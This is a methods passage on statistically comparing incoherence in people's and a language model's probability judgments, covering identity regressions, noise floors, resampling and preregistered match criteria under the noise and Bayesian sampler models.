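The next step is to regress the deviation on W − 2k, where W is the term balance and k is the required value. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates d. For the eight identities, k is zero, so the predictor is W.

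A standard regression on the eight identities has a hidden flaw. Because the identities share terms, only three of them are independent, and the slope works out as exactly

(3 × Z5 + Z6) / 4.

Neither Z5 nor Z6 contains an "or" judgment, so the slope doesn't use those judgments. The slope also depends on which event the researcher happens to call A. For the second set of weather pairs that Costello and Watts tested in 2016, the slope is 0.26 with their labels and 0.22 with A and B swapped.

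Leaving out Z2, whose sign depends on the labels, solves the second problem. The "or" questions can help with the first, through identities such as

P(A or B) + P(A or not B) − P(A) = 1.

Here W is 1 and k is 1, so W − 2k is −1 and a pull towards one half should make the sum too low. The shrinking respondent gives 0.50 + 0.74 − 0.34 = 0.90, which is 0.10 below the required value. Someone who raised every answer by 0.10 would have the same slope as the shrinking respondent on the original eight identities, but their sum for this one would be 0.10 too high. Adding this identity and its mirror image, with A and B exchanged, makes the regression a better test of whether answers move towards one half.

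#### Noise and uncertainty

Absolute deviations are never zero when answers vary, so they need a noise floor, which is the deviation a coherent respondent with the same variation would show. Li and colleagues estimate it by asking every question twice. If a model's answers for rain and no rain sum to 1.04 the first time and 0.98 the second, the difference is 0.06. Dividing by the square root of two gives 0.042, because the difference between two noisy sums varies more than one sum does. The floor is the average of these values over all pairs. Potash's correction for rewording serves a similar purpose when the wording changes between repeats.

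The researcher should also plot the variance of the repeated answers to each question against their average. *Noise in Cognition*, a review by Adam Sanborn and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the relative frequency of shapes on a screen. Their answers varied most near one half, and the variation looked like that of counts from a small sample. A model that gives the same number every time can't produce this curve, even if its average errors resemble people's. The researcher should compare the heights of the two curves and the positions of their ends, as well as whether both have a hump.

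Confidence intervals should come from resampling the pairs of events. A computer draws 24 pairs at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and keeps all the questions, wordings and calls for each pair together. It then recalculates the slope. After it repeats this process several thousand times, the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. For people, the computer should resample participants too. Resampling individual calls would make the interval far too narrow, because five answers to the same question contain much less information than answers about five different pairs.

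### Is the pull constant?

Two respondents can have the same average slope of 0.25 but very different results on individual pairs. Suppose one respondent's deviations on three pairs are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, and another's are 0, 0.10 and 0.65. Both sets average 0.25, but only the first could come from a constant pull.

To check this, the researcher can average each pair's deviation over wordings and repeats, measure how much these averages differ between pairs, and subtract the part that noise would explain. If the pull is constant, nothing should remain. In Potash's results, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few, so its average error describes hardly any of its answers.

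People may fail this check too, since the Dublin students' errors also varied between pairs. If they do, the comparison should test whether people and the model make their largest errors on the same pairs. Plotting the errors against the probabilities of the events also helps to distinguish a constant pull, which would produce a flat line, from averaging with unequal weights, which would not.

### A test with conditional probabilities

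The regression can't separate the noise model from the Bayesian sampler, but the "if" questions can if the researcher chooses the pairs well. The measure is the probability of A rebuilt with the law of total probability, minus the direct judgment of A. This difference averages zero in the original noise model. In the Bayesian sampler it averages

2d(1 − 2d) × [P(A if B) − P(A if not B)] × [½ − P(B)],

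where the probabilities are the underlying ones. The second factor measures how closely the events are linked, and the third how far B is from 50%.

Rain and cold would be a poor choice for this test because, with d at 0.1, the predicted difference is 0.16 × 0.33 × 0.10, or about 0.005, which is too small to detect. For ice and frost, it is 0.16 × 0.78 × 0.40, or 0.05. The study therefore needs closely linked pairs, which should give positive differences for rare events and negative ones for common events. Near-synonyms are closely linked but might confuse people, so better examples would be owning a horse and having ridden one in the past week (rare), or owning a smartphone and using the internet every day (common).

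The predicted difference also depends on d. The first factor is largest when d is 0.25, the Dublin students' average, and the predicted difference for ice and frost is then 0.08. The factor falls to zero when d is 0.5, so someone who always answers 50% passes the test. It is also tiny for a nearly coherent model. If d is 0.01, even ice and frost would produce a difference of only 0.006, so a result of zero from such a model wouldn't show which theory is right.

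### What would count as a match

Researchers should write down what would count as a match before they see any answers. Jhang published such a plan in October 2026, including the smallest effects that would matter. Lin recommends naming one or a few main tests in advance, because model calls are so cheap that researchers can easily try many prompts and report only the one that worked.

| Claim | Results that would support it |
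|---|---|
| Same pattern | In people and in the model, errors rise with W − 2k in every wording and exceed the noise floor, and answers follow the known frequencies |
| Same size | The difference between the two slopes, with its whole confidence interval, lies within a margin set in advance, such as 0.05 |
| Same mechanism | Errors are large on the same pairs, the conditional differences and variance curves agree, and changes to the supposed process have the predicted effects |

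Requiring answers to follow the known frequencies excludes a model that always says 50%. Fallacies need a separate comparison. A model would show a pattern of fallacies similar to people's if it committed both single and double fallacies more often than the noise in its answers explains, and on the same pairs as people do.

Failing to find a difference is not enough to show that people's and a model's errors are the same size. Suppose the slopes are 0.25 for people and 0.21 for a model, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.10. The difference is not statistically significant, but it could be as large as 0.10. An interval from −0.01 to 0.04 would meet the criterion for equal size.

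Effects should be compared in percentage points. Many psychology papers divide them by the standard deviation of the answers, but Lin notes that models' answers often vary much less than people's. If the standard deviation is 25 points for people and 2 for a model, the same 5-point error is 0.2 standard deviations for people and 2.5 for the model. Lin also warns that averages are comparable only if the questions measure the same thing in both groups. The known frequencies help check this because they can show whether a model is calculating its answers while people are estimating theirs.

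Matching answers alone don't establish that people and models share a mechanism. If the Bayesian sampler is right about people, a time limit should leave them with fewer samples and increase their slope. If a model works in the same way, reducing its supposed samples should have the same effect, but it is not obvious how to reduce them. A lower reasoning setting might do this, though it may only stop the model from calculating. Lin would therefore also require experiments inside the model, such as disabling some of its components or copying internal activity from one question to another. To support the Bayesian sampler, researchers would have to find something in the network that acts as a shared prior, and show that weakening it makes answers to many different questions less cautious and more coherent.
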